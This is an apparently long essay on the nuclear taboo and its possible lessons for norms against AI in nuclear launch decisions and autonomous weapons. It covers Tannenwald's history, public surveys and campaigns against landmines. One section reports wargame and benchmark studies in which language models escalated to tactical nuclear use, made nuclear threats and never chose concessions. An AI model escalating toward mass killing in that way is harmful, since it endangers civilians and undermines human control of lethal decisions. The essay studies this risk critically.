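# The Nuclear Taboo as a Model for Norms Against Dangerous AI

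## What the nuclear taboo is and how Tannenwald says it formed

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, even though the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them in the 1980s and armed forces had detailed plans for firing them. Many observers had expected nuclear weapons to be used again. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some would go off within ten years at the most.

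The usual explanation for why leaders have not used nuclear weapons is that they feared retaliation. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks deterrence is only part of the explanation. In articles from 1999 and 2005 and a book from 2007, she argued that people also came to see the use of nuclear weapons as wrong, and that this belief, which she calls the nuclear taboo, restrained leaders who had little retaliation to fear. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence now cite the taboo as a precedent for prohibiting certain uses of AI, or building certain kinds of AI at all.

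### A belief about first use

In her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald defines the taboo as "a powerful de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". A state that answered a nuclear attack in kind would not break it. The prohibition is "de facto" because it does not rest on law. When she wrote, no treaty expressly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does so, but only for its members, none of which has nuclear weapons. She also insists that the taboo is the belief, not the behaviour, which makes it one possible explanation for why states have not used nuclear weapons in eighty years.

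In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) defines a norm as a standard of right and wrong for a given kind of actor, and a taboo as an especially forceful norm about something dangerous, which people do not do, say or touch. She thinks the prohibition on using nuclear weapons qualifies as a taboo partly because it has a bright line. Any nuclear explosion in war crosses it, whatever the size of the bomb, and everyone would know at once. She also notes that political and military leaders began to say "taboo" in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use for the word to describe. She admits that the fit is loose, because the nuclear taboo leaves states free to own the weapons and prepare to fire them, whereas the Hindu taboo on eating beef does not coexist with stocks of beef and plans to eat it.

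The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks this looseness makes "taboo" the wrong word. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) argues that taboos forbid even discussing their violation, whereas nuclear states have written strategies for using the weapons and have considered using them in many crises. He prefers the term "tradition of non-use". In his account, the effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that the attacker's reputation would suffer. Governments foresee this and deter themselves, and their restraint becomes an expectation. This account doesn't require anyone to feel moral revulsion, and it allows that a government under enough pressure can drop the tradition. Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear weapons, has likewise attributed non-use to prudence and worry about precedent.

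Tannenwald replies that leaders talked about an obligation, and that prohibitions are seldom complete at first but make exceptions harder to justify. Non-use is consistent with either a taboo or a tradition, so the record cannot settle this argument. A violation could, because a tradition lasts only as long as others keep to it, while a taboo can survive a breach and make the violator an outcast. No such violation has happened, and Tannenwald concedes that even a limited nuclear strike might set a precedent that destroys the taboo, which brings her fairly close to Paul's position. The remaining evidence is about what people think. Surveys give her little support (*Atomic Aversion*, an experiment with American respondents, found only a weak aversion to nuclear use), so her case rests mainly on what leaders said when they had the option of using nuclear weapons.

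### The argument against deterrence alone

The core of the argument is already in Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, the article that grew into the book. It comes out roughly like this:

1. If fear of nuclear retaliation explains non-use, nuclear states should hold back when the enemy can retaliate in kind, and not otherwise.
2. They have also held back when the enemy could not. The United States did so in the first decade of the nuclear age, when it had a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead, and again in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. Britain did so in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did so in Afghanistan, where it was losing.
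3. So something besides fear of retaliation was at work.
4. Other material explanations, such as a shortage of bombs or of good targets, do not account for everything leaders said when they weighed nuclear use.
5. So a belief about right and wrong belongs in the explanation.

Tannenwald adds some puzzles that support the same conclusion. Nuclear weapons did not stop China, North Vietnam, Argentina or Iraq from attacking the forces of nuclear states, perhaps because those governments did not expect a nuclear response. Countries such as Sweden and Switzerland did not build nuclear weapons, although they could have and had no guarantee of American protection.

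Paul accepts that deterrence alone fails as an explanation. Only the fourth premise needs defending, and the Gulf War shows how Tannenwald defends it and where her defence is weak. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, it had the world's fourth-largest conventional army but no nuclear weapons. Carol Atkinson, reviewing *The Nuclear Taboo* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, lists five rival explanations that the book considers: deterrence, fear of setting a precedent, lack of military usefulness, lack of means, and a general decline of major war.

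Deterrence does not explain why the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons against Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and although it did have chemical weapons, President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that even a chemical attack would not bring a nuclear response. The United States also had the means, since American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons would have had military uses as well. A small one could have destroyed massed troops or buried bunkers in open desert with few civilians nearby, and some reports at the time suggested that this might have killed fewer people on both sides than conventional weapons would. The decline-of-war thesis does not apply because it concerns wars between major powers.

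Concern about precedent is harder to rule out as an explanation. Tannenwald says the main material restraint in 1991 was the uncertain long-term consequences of using nuclear weapons, and that debates at the time mixed these concerns with the taboo. CIA director William Webster said that breaking a 45-year taboo would seem so "appalling" that the United States should not consider it. His remark could reflect his own revulsion or a calculation about other people's.

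Another explanation for why the coalition did not use nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War is that it did not need them to win. Tannenwald grants this, but asks why anyone would treat nuclear weapons as a last resort unless they were already stigmatized. That is a fair question, but she also concedes that the dire circumstances in which a president might want the bomb never really arose in 1991. The case is therefore good evidence of how officials had come to think about nuclear weapons, but not of whether the taboo would hold under pressure.

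The United States accepted a humiliating defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of nuclear retaliation had very little to do with it. Fear of a wider war with China mattered more, so the taboo is not the only possible explanation. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners some hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to hurl conventional explosives or metal projectiles, so that the target would feel only conventional effects. In one version the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. By Cohen's account, the planners opposed them all. He was a nuclear weapons enthusiast with a grievance, but if his account is right, their opposition is hard to explain by concerns about blast, fallout and targets.

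Tannenwald's conclusion is more modest than the word "taboo" suggests. In her book she says that the taboo is not the only explanation for non-use and that she does not claim it explains most of it. Luck also played a part. She argues that the overall pattern of non-use cannot be explained without the taboo, which made nuclear use less likely but did not rule it out. Her evidence is also American, and she grants that norms may more easily influence an open democracy that sees itself as humanitarian. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. That estimate implies the agencies did not believe Putin found nuclear use unthinkable.

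### What the taboo does

Tannenwald separates three effects of the taboo. One, the regulative effect, restrains leaders from doing something they might otherwise do. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted in the same discussion that the United States could not use one given world opinion at the time. Both men treated the taboo as a constraint that other people's beliefs imposed on them, and neither thought that nuclear use was wrong.

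The constitutive effect goes deeper, shaping the categories people think with and their idea of who they are. When someone asked John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, about using tactical nuclear weapons in the Gulf, he reportedly answered, "we just don't do things like that". His reply appeals to what sort of country the United States is rather than weighing the consequences.

A taboo can also have a permissive effect, in which forbidding one thing shields similar things from criticism. In the Gulf War the coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials likened to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and very large numbers of civilians later died from disease and from lack of food, water and medical care. Attention to nuclear weapons made the permitted weapons look better than they were, and officials said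 they could do equivalent damage without the moral drawback of going nuclear.

### How the line came to exist

There was effectively no nuclear taboo in 1945. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, according to Tannenwald's 2005 article (her earlier article gives 80 percent). The destruction was also comparable to that of conventional bombing. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and the Hiroshima bomb killed an estimated 70,000 to 80,000 immediately. The air force saw the atomic bomb as a better way to carry out the kind of bombing it already did.

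Poison gas offered another precedent. Armies had used it in the First World War but not in the Second, and in June 1945 a group of atomic scientists suggested in the Franck report that the bomb might also be left unused. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, seems to have feared the comparison with gas, since he and the War Department worked to play down reports of radiation sickness from Japan. So people had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, against opposition, because physics alone did not establish it.

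Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the taboo developed: choices by individual leaders, normative power politics, pressure from society, and repeated non-use. In an early example of the first, President Truman refused to give the military custody of the bomb and in 1946 put it under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, with the decision to use it reserved to the president. He said the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it kills women and children, and so had to be treated differently from rifles and cannon. Truman also began an enormous nuclear buildup, so his legacy is mixed. But Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all.

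Diplomats then named the new category "weapons of mass destruction." In August 1948 a United Nations commission defined it to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable effect. The phrasing came from Vannevar Bush, head of American wartime research. He later said he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons, but the definition put the atomic bomb in the same class as poison gas.

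Normative power politics is Tannenwald's term for one state's attempt to delegitimize the weapons that give its rival an advantage. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army and relied less on nuclear weapons, so a ban on their use would have weakened it less. It regularly proposed a ban through the 1940s and 1950s while it built its own bombs. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to prohibit nuclear weapons, and by Tannenwald's count 500 million people signed. American officials dismissed such moves as propaganda. They largely were, but they still worked because many people who didn't support the Soviet Union also feared nuclear weapons. Both superpowers felt obliged to take part in disarmament talks for the sake of appearances, and the talks kept people discussing the idea that a weapon could be illegitimate.

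Public pressure against nuclear weapons grew after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Scientists and campaigners publicized the effects of radioactive fallout, traces of which had turned up in milk products, and the public began to see the bomb more as a kind of poison than as a very large explosive. Leaders then had to reckon with voters and allies who found the bomb abhorrent. By the mid-1950s, American polls showed majority support for a policy of no first use, well before most leaders considered it. The antinuclear movement did not achieve the disarmament it wanted, but in SGI Quarterly's 2010 interview, *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald says that its great contribution was to make it impossible to think of the bomb as just another weapon.

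The Eisenhower administration tried to make nuclear weapons just another weapon. A policy paper of October 1953 called for treating them as conventional, and NATO adopted first use of tactical nuclear weapons the following year. Eisenhower told a press conference in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them as one would use a bullet. Dulles campaigned in speeches and articles against what he called a "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. By 1958 the effort had failed, and Eisenhower remarked that the new thermonuclear weapons were not as powerful as world opinion. This is probably Tannenwald's best evidence, because men who wanted the taboo gone complained about it in private meetings, where they had no foreign audience to impress. The attempt may not have been the last. Joe Cirincione, an arms control analyst, argued in *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026), reprinted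 by nuclear-news, that a review now under way in Washington may revive battlefield nuclear weapons and plans for their early use.

The remaining pathway is repeated non-use, which does not require good motives. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike made a later strike look more like a breach, whether the reason was moral scruple, caution or a shortage of bombs. Tannenwald compares this to custom in international law, where long practice turns into obligation. The Korean War shows how much chance was involved. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China that included atomic weapons, and a few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms. If they had refused, the war might have set a precedent for using nuclear weapons.

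After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, governments began to write parts of the taboo into agreements. The United States accepted its first legal restriction on nuclear use in 1967, when it joined the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it still refused any general ban. Protesters also helped maintain the taboo. In 1977 and 1978 they fought the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon with less blast and more radiation, and President Carter shelved it. On paper the bomb was hardly more inhumane than existing warheads, but its opponents feared that a more usable weapon would blur the boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons.

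Nuclear arsenals grew while the taboo formed. The American stockpile went from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, and eventually to tens of thousands. Tannenwald does not think this refutes her argument. American leaders came to believe that they should not use the weapons, but they still wanted to deter the Soviet Union with them. They bought more weapons and drew up more elaborate plans to make a threat that was not fully believed more credible. The taboo restrained the use of nuclear weapons but not their possession. Limits on the arsenals came from treaties. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf 2026) notes that the last of these between the United States and Russia, New START, expired on February 5, 2026, with no negotiations under way to replace it.

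## The taboo in people, in AI models and in nuclear launch decisions

Tannenwald's evidence comes mostly from what leaders said in private. If the taboo is a shared belief, it should also appear when researchers ask people about nuclear use. How strongly people hold it matters for AI, because one argument for keeping machines out of launch decisions depends on people having an inhibition that machines lack.

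### What people say about using the bomb

For *Atomic Aversion*, the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda. Respondents were much more willing to use a nuclear weapon when it was more likely than conventional weapons to destroy the target. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they worried that other states might later follow the example against the United States or its allies. This worry about precedent fits Paul's tradition of non-use better than it fits a taboo.

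Sagan and Valentino then tested a harsher scenario, modelled on President Truman's choice in 1945. In it, the United States is fighting a ground war in Iran that it will eventually win, but only after losing about 20,000 troops. It could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and two million in another. Nearly 60 percent of respondents backed the strike that would kill two million.

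*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger run of the same scenario, with 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024. The researchers varied the number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention troop deaths. People who disliked nuclear weapons became more accepting of them as the number rose, and even 100 deaths produced significant support for the larger bomb. Respondents were also more supportive of a strike that cut American losses from 8,000 to zero than of one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 troops. They seem to have been weighing lives, though unevenly, rather than obeying a prohibition. Some respondents may still have refused on principle at every number, but a taboo is supposed to be widely shared.

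In the best-known reply, *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with some changes. In the original, people had to choose between bombing the city and losing more troops. When Carpenter and Montgomery let people answer in their own words, most rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst. Over 80 percent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Asking people to think about law and ethics before the question about the strike made them much less likely to approve it.

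Conversely, people who had just considered bombing the Iranian city were more likely to say that bombing civilians is legal. The norm seems to be real but easy to switch on and off, which is a problem for anyone hoping it will work unprompted in a crisis. It is also a norm about bombing civilians, so someone who objects to destroying a city might not object to using a small nuclear weapon on a tank column. Tannenwald's taboo is supposed to cover both.

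There is a little evidence for the broader prohibition. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russian respondents would not support even a demonstrative nuclear explosion in an unpopulated area. Concern for civilians does not explain this well, though fear of escalation might.

Evidence on whether the war in Ukraine has weakened the nuclear taboo is mixed so far. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, Smetana and Onderco found that Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after the invasion, despite the threats from Moscow. But Europeans surveyed in both September 2020 and June 2022 became more willing to see nuclear weapons used. *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine*, a June 2026 conference paper, should eventually give a better answer. Its researchers repeated pre-invasion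 experiments with 13,200 respondents and ran paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India, but the abstract gives no results.

### Whether leaders are different

Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that most people know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them, which helps explain why their views differ from those of national security elites. If public support for nuclear use is as high and as changeable as the surveys suggest, non-use may depend on the restraint of those elites, since the public does not launch nuclear weapons.

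But elites pay attention to the public. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support for a strike made them significantly more willing to endorse first use against a non-nuclear adversary (Peace Research Center Prague, *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?*, 2025). The effect was weaker when the strike would be retaliation. The influence of public opinion on elites matches Dulles's experience during the Korean War, and it means that weak public aversion is a problem for the taboo, at least once leaders learn how weak it is.

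In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) think the whole debate is badly framed. Researchers keep testing "rational" explanations of non-use against "normative" ones, but each label covers several mechanisms that can have conflicting effects. Goddard and Larkin distinguish five mechanisms and show why the differences matter by asking what happens as states acquire small, accurate nuclear weapons.

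| Mechanism | Why leaders hold back | What small, accurate weapons might do |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Retaliation would cause unacceptable damage | Make use more likely, because each strike destroys less |
| Credibility | The enemy would probably carry out its threat to retaliate | Make use less likely, because threats become easier to believe |
| Taboo | Nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves | Change little, because the weapons are still nuclear |
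| Civilian immunity | Nuclear weapons kill too many civilians | Make use more likely, because a strike can claim to spare civilians |
| Contestation | Opponents of use are winning the argument about which norms apply | Give advocates of use new arguments, with an uncertain result |

The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman warheads and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. Someone who objected only to the civilian deaths would have much less reason to object to the more precise strike. But Goddard and Larkin warn that even a small nuclear weapon would devastate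 a city, and that fire and radiation are hard to predict.

The mechanism that surveys miss most often is contestation, in which people who hold several norms at once, such as protecting civilians and defending their own country, argue about which one applies. Goddard and Larkin point to drones, which let governments justify "targeted killing" as a precise form of self-defence and so unsettled an older norm against assassination. On this view, a survey showing 60 percent support for a strike records an argument at one moment, and Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents changed their answers because somebody had reminded them of the other side.

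My own reading would be too strong if it said there is no taboo.

Surveys measure what people would accept in a hypothetical war that has no consequences for them, whereas the officials in Tannenwald's documents were making decisions about real wars. The surveys do show, however, that ordinary people do not reliably recoil from nuclear use.

### Whether AI models hold back

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they might have picked up the taboo from it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

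On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of them. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

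By Payne's count, 95 percent of the games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning use of smaller weapons for battlefield purposes. Here is how often each model reached each level:

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own because it includes all-out wars that no model chose. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule pushed it up from a lower rung. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. The "tactical use" column may also overstate how often models used nuclear weapons, because the ladder places threats of strategic attack above actual tactical use. A model that jumped straight to such a threat would be counted in that column without having fired anything.

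The models behaved quite differently. Claude escalated steadily to strategic threats and stopped there. Gemini was erratic. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of games without one. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models. Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools and drew the line between tactical use and total annihilation, whereas people have not used nuclear weapons in war at all since 1945. GPT-5.2 expressed no revulsion either, but it repeatedly limited its strikes to military targets and avoided population centres. In Goddard and Larkin's terms, this restraint looks more like civilian immunity than the nuclear taboo.

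Several features of the game limit what we can conclude from it. The states were fictional, the game had winners, and Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Most importantly, no people played the same game for comparison. People might also be more willing to use nuclear weapons in a game than in reality, although Reid Pauly's study of Cold War wargames found that the officials who played them worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers.

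The results of a second test were much calmer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by experts. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

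GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the gap between their results. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in roughly 27 percent of such games, which is still well short of 64 percent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the setting, since a player losing a long contest against an armed opponent is under pressures that a single multiple-choice question does not create.

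Jensen and colleagues' result is consistent with the nuclear taboo, as they say, but it is also consistent with ordinary caution. As with people, a record of non-use does not establish a belief that use is wrong. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which might reflect real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. If models have absorbed any taboo from human writing, it may depend on whose writing they draw on.

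Neither study has a human baseline. The closest comparison comes from a wargame about a US-China crisis, without nuclear options, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The evidence that models are less inhibited than people is therefore only suggestive, and it applies only to the model versions tested.

### The case for leaving the decision to humans

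Leaders may have held back partly because nuclear use horrified them, or because they expected it to horrify others. If so, a machine deciding in their place might weigh the consequences, including civilian deaths, and still lack whatever made the officials in Tannenwald's documents hesitate. Handing over the decision would then remove one of the restraints on nuclear use without anyone having argued against that restraint. This is a reason for a norm that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons.

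The argument depends on which of the five mechanisms keeps leaders from using nuclear weapons. If leaders fear retaliation, a machine could in principle take that into account. If they fear for their reputation, as Dulles did, they will still have that fear when they install a machine, because the world will blame the government that built it. Only personal revulsion clearly disappears with delegation, and the surveys suggest that many people feel too little of it to support the argument. An engineer might also point out that a machine with a fixed rule against striking first would be more reliable than an angry president.

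A fixed rule is only as reliable as the machine's ability to tell a first strike from a reply, and a false alarm would make the two look alike. The nuclear taboo doesn't protect against this error, because a system that retaliated automatically would not break it. A norm of human control would therefore have to be a new one that borrows some of the taboo's moral force but prohibits something else.

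It would also have to overcome the temptation to automate nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments on how people perceive threats that rely on automated systems. They found, in Payne's summary, that such threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. This fits deterrence theory, since an enemy may doubt that a human leader would order a catastrophic retaliation but has less reason to doubt a machine that will retaliate automatically. Automation becomes more useful as the taboo grows stronger, because a government that everyone believes is reluctant to use nuclear weapons gains the most from giving up the choice.

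This does not refute the case for human control, but it shows why self-interest alone might not lead states to keep it. A threat that no human can call off is more believable, but it is also more dangerous when something goes wrong. In Payne's games, accidents occurred in 86 percent of matches, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks. That rate is an artefact of the rules, but the problem also exists outside the games.

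### Advice that shapes a human decision

Even under a strict rule about who gives the launch order, AI models could summarize intelligence, estimate casualties and draft the options that a president chooses from. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal.

The survey experiments suggest another route. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, people appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative was a strike that would kill millions. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the choice without recommending anything. Human planners have been writing such lists for decades and can do this too, but an AI system could do it without anyone intending it. A leader who sees the output of a single run would not know that another run might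 have left the nuclear option out.

The same sensitivity could also favour restraint. If a question about law and ethics makes people less willing to bomb a city, an advisory system could present that question every time. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes newer work by Sagan and Valentino in which most messages against nuclear use lost their effect once people heard counterarguments, but the warning that American use might set a precedent for attacks on America or its allies remained effective. Designers could use this research to make a system encourage caution or discourage it.

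### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made similar statements: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea had not.

These statements cover only the decision itself, so AI can still shape the information and options behind it. The norm is also hard to check, though it is clear on paper. Everyone would know if a state used a nuclear weapon, but outsiders cannot easily see whether a human decided to use it. Even insiders might disagree about how much a human who followed a machine's advice had decided. The norm could even have a permissive effect of the kind Tannenwald describes, if officials come to treat a human signature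 at the end of the process as proof that the rest needs no scrutiny.

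## Stigmatizing autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous conventional weapons since 2014, ten years before Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear launch. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched in 2013, wants a treaty against such weapons.

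### The argument for a taboo

Set out as premises, the case goes like this:

1. Campaigners can make an ordinary weapon illegitimate by getting people to see it as the same kind of thing as a weapon they already abhor.
2. Most people think that a machine should not decide to kill someone.
3. Bans can succeed even when major military powers oppose them.
4. So a prohibition on autonomous weapons could form over the objections of the states that build them.

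The usual precedents for stigmatizing autonomous weapons are the bans on landmines and blinding lasers. Hansen (2014), in *From nuclear bombs to killer robots*, instead uses the atomic bomb as a warning. She argues that Americans accepted the bomb because it came with victory, and accepted armed drones because they came after the attacks of September 11. Hansen thought campaigners could stigmatize autonomous weapons before anyone used them, since there was no emergency to make the public accept them. That was a reasonable hope in 2014, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Tannenwald's history is more encouraging for campaigners who start after a weapon has been accepted, because the nuclear taboo formed after the public had celebrated the bomb.

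Landmines show how a weapon's reputation can change. Armies long regarded them as legal, defensive and indispensable. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how campaigners published injury data from field hospitals, exhibited photographs of people who had lost limbs, and disputed the mines' military value. The campaigners also drew on the stigma of weapons of mass destruction. They argued that mines likewise threaten masses of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their users' control, so states should ban them just as absolutely.

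In 1996 Canada launched talks outside the United Nations on banning antipersonnel mines. A two-thirds majority could make decisions, and only states that favoured a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States tried to weaken the text, but governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer credited it with almost ending the use, production and trade of these mines, and with influencing even states that had not joined.

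The 1995 ban on blinding lasers looks like a closer match, because governments agreed on it before the weapons were fully operational. But it is poor evidence that a ban can succeed against the wishes of the major powers. The United States switched from opposing the ban to leading it, and then got the narrow wording it wanted, which covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently.

Poison gas is a less clear precedent. Its opponents succeeded in framing it as uncivilized, and nearly every state has joined the treaty against chemical weapons. But *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026) cites an account on which Hitler avoided large-scale gas warfare mainly because he feared that the Allies would gas Germany in return. On that account, he was restrained mainly by deterrence, so historians of gas disagree over whether stigma or deterrence explains restraint, as Tannenwald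 and her critics do over nuclear weapons.

### Why autonomy is hard to stigmatize

Rosert and Sauer also want a prohibition, but they think the campaign copied the strategy used against landmines without asking whether autonomous weapons resemble them.

Rosert and Sauer's main objection is that autonomy is a function, not an object. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and the degree of autonomy can vary from one task to the next. The same drone might have a pilot in the morning and choose its own targets in the afternoon, and an observer on the ground could not tell the difference. They cite Tannenwald on the importance of bright lines for stigma. An autonomous attack lacks the bright line that a nuclear explosion provides.

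Victims and images of autonomous weapons are also scarce. Landmines leave amputees and lasers leave blind people, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. The phrase "killer robots" evokes the Terminator instead, which attracts attention but makes the problem look like science fiction. Opponents of a ban can then say that the discussion is premature. The case against blinding lasers was held up for a similar reason in the 1970s, when diplomats classed them as future weapons and worried instead about napalm, which was already in use.

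Another claim is that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, meaning that they cannot tell civilians from combatants. The campaign relied on it heavily because it had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer agree that machines are bad at telling them apart, but point out that the objection weakens as the machines improve. It also leaves room for compromises, such as allowing the weapons on the high seas, where there are few civilians. Objections to nuclear weapons that rest on civilian deaths have the same weakness, as Goddard and Larkin's example of the small, accurate bomb shows.

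Rosert and Sauer recommend a rule that requires human control over the use of force, instead of a ban on a category of weapon that has no agreed definition. Governments would not have to list every possible autonomous weapon, but they would still have to define "control", which is also difficult, and much of the rule's effect would depend on their definition.

### The argument from dignity

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, would also shift the moral argument to human dignity. They hold that an autonomous weapon violates this dignity because it reduces the person it kills to a data point, without any understanding of what taking a life means. This objection applies to soldiers as much as to civilians, and better sensors don't answer it.

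Suppose an autonomous weapon guards a checkpoint and kills three civilians in circumstances where frightened soldiers would have killed ten. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended autonomous weapons on roughly these grounds, since machines do not act from fear, hatred or revenge. Anyone who objected only to civilian deaths should prefer the machine. Rosert and Sauer would still reject it, because they call delegating the decision to kill unacceptable under any circumstances. Their position is hard to defend in this case, where using soldiers instead would kill seven more people.

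They do answer a related objection, that the victims are just as dead whether a person or a machine killed them. One reply is that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary and denies the victim recognition as a human being. This seems to me a weak argument against autonomous weapons in particular, since people killed by artillery shells get no more recognition.

Their other reply is that if no soldier carries the burden of having killed, citizens of the country using the weapons may stop caring what their armed forces do. This is more persuasive, but it is a prediction about consequences, so someone has to weigh it against the seven lives. Rosert and Sauer chose to argue from dignity partly to avoid that kind of calculation.

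In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) add the practical concern that machines have lacked the judgement about context needed to decide whether an armed man at the checkpoint is a fighter. Even a well-behaved machine, they note, is only as good as the purposes of the people who deploy it. They also report the ethicist Amanda Sharkey's warning against resting the whole case on dignity, because people disagree about what the word means.

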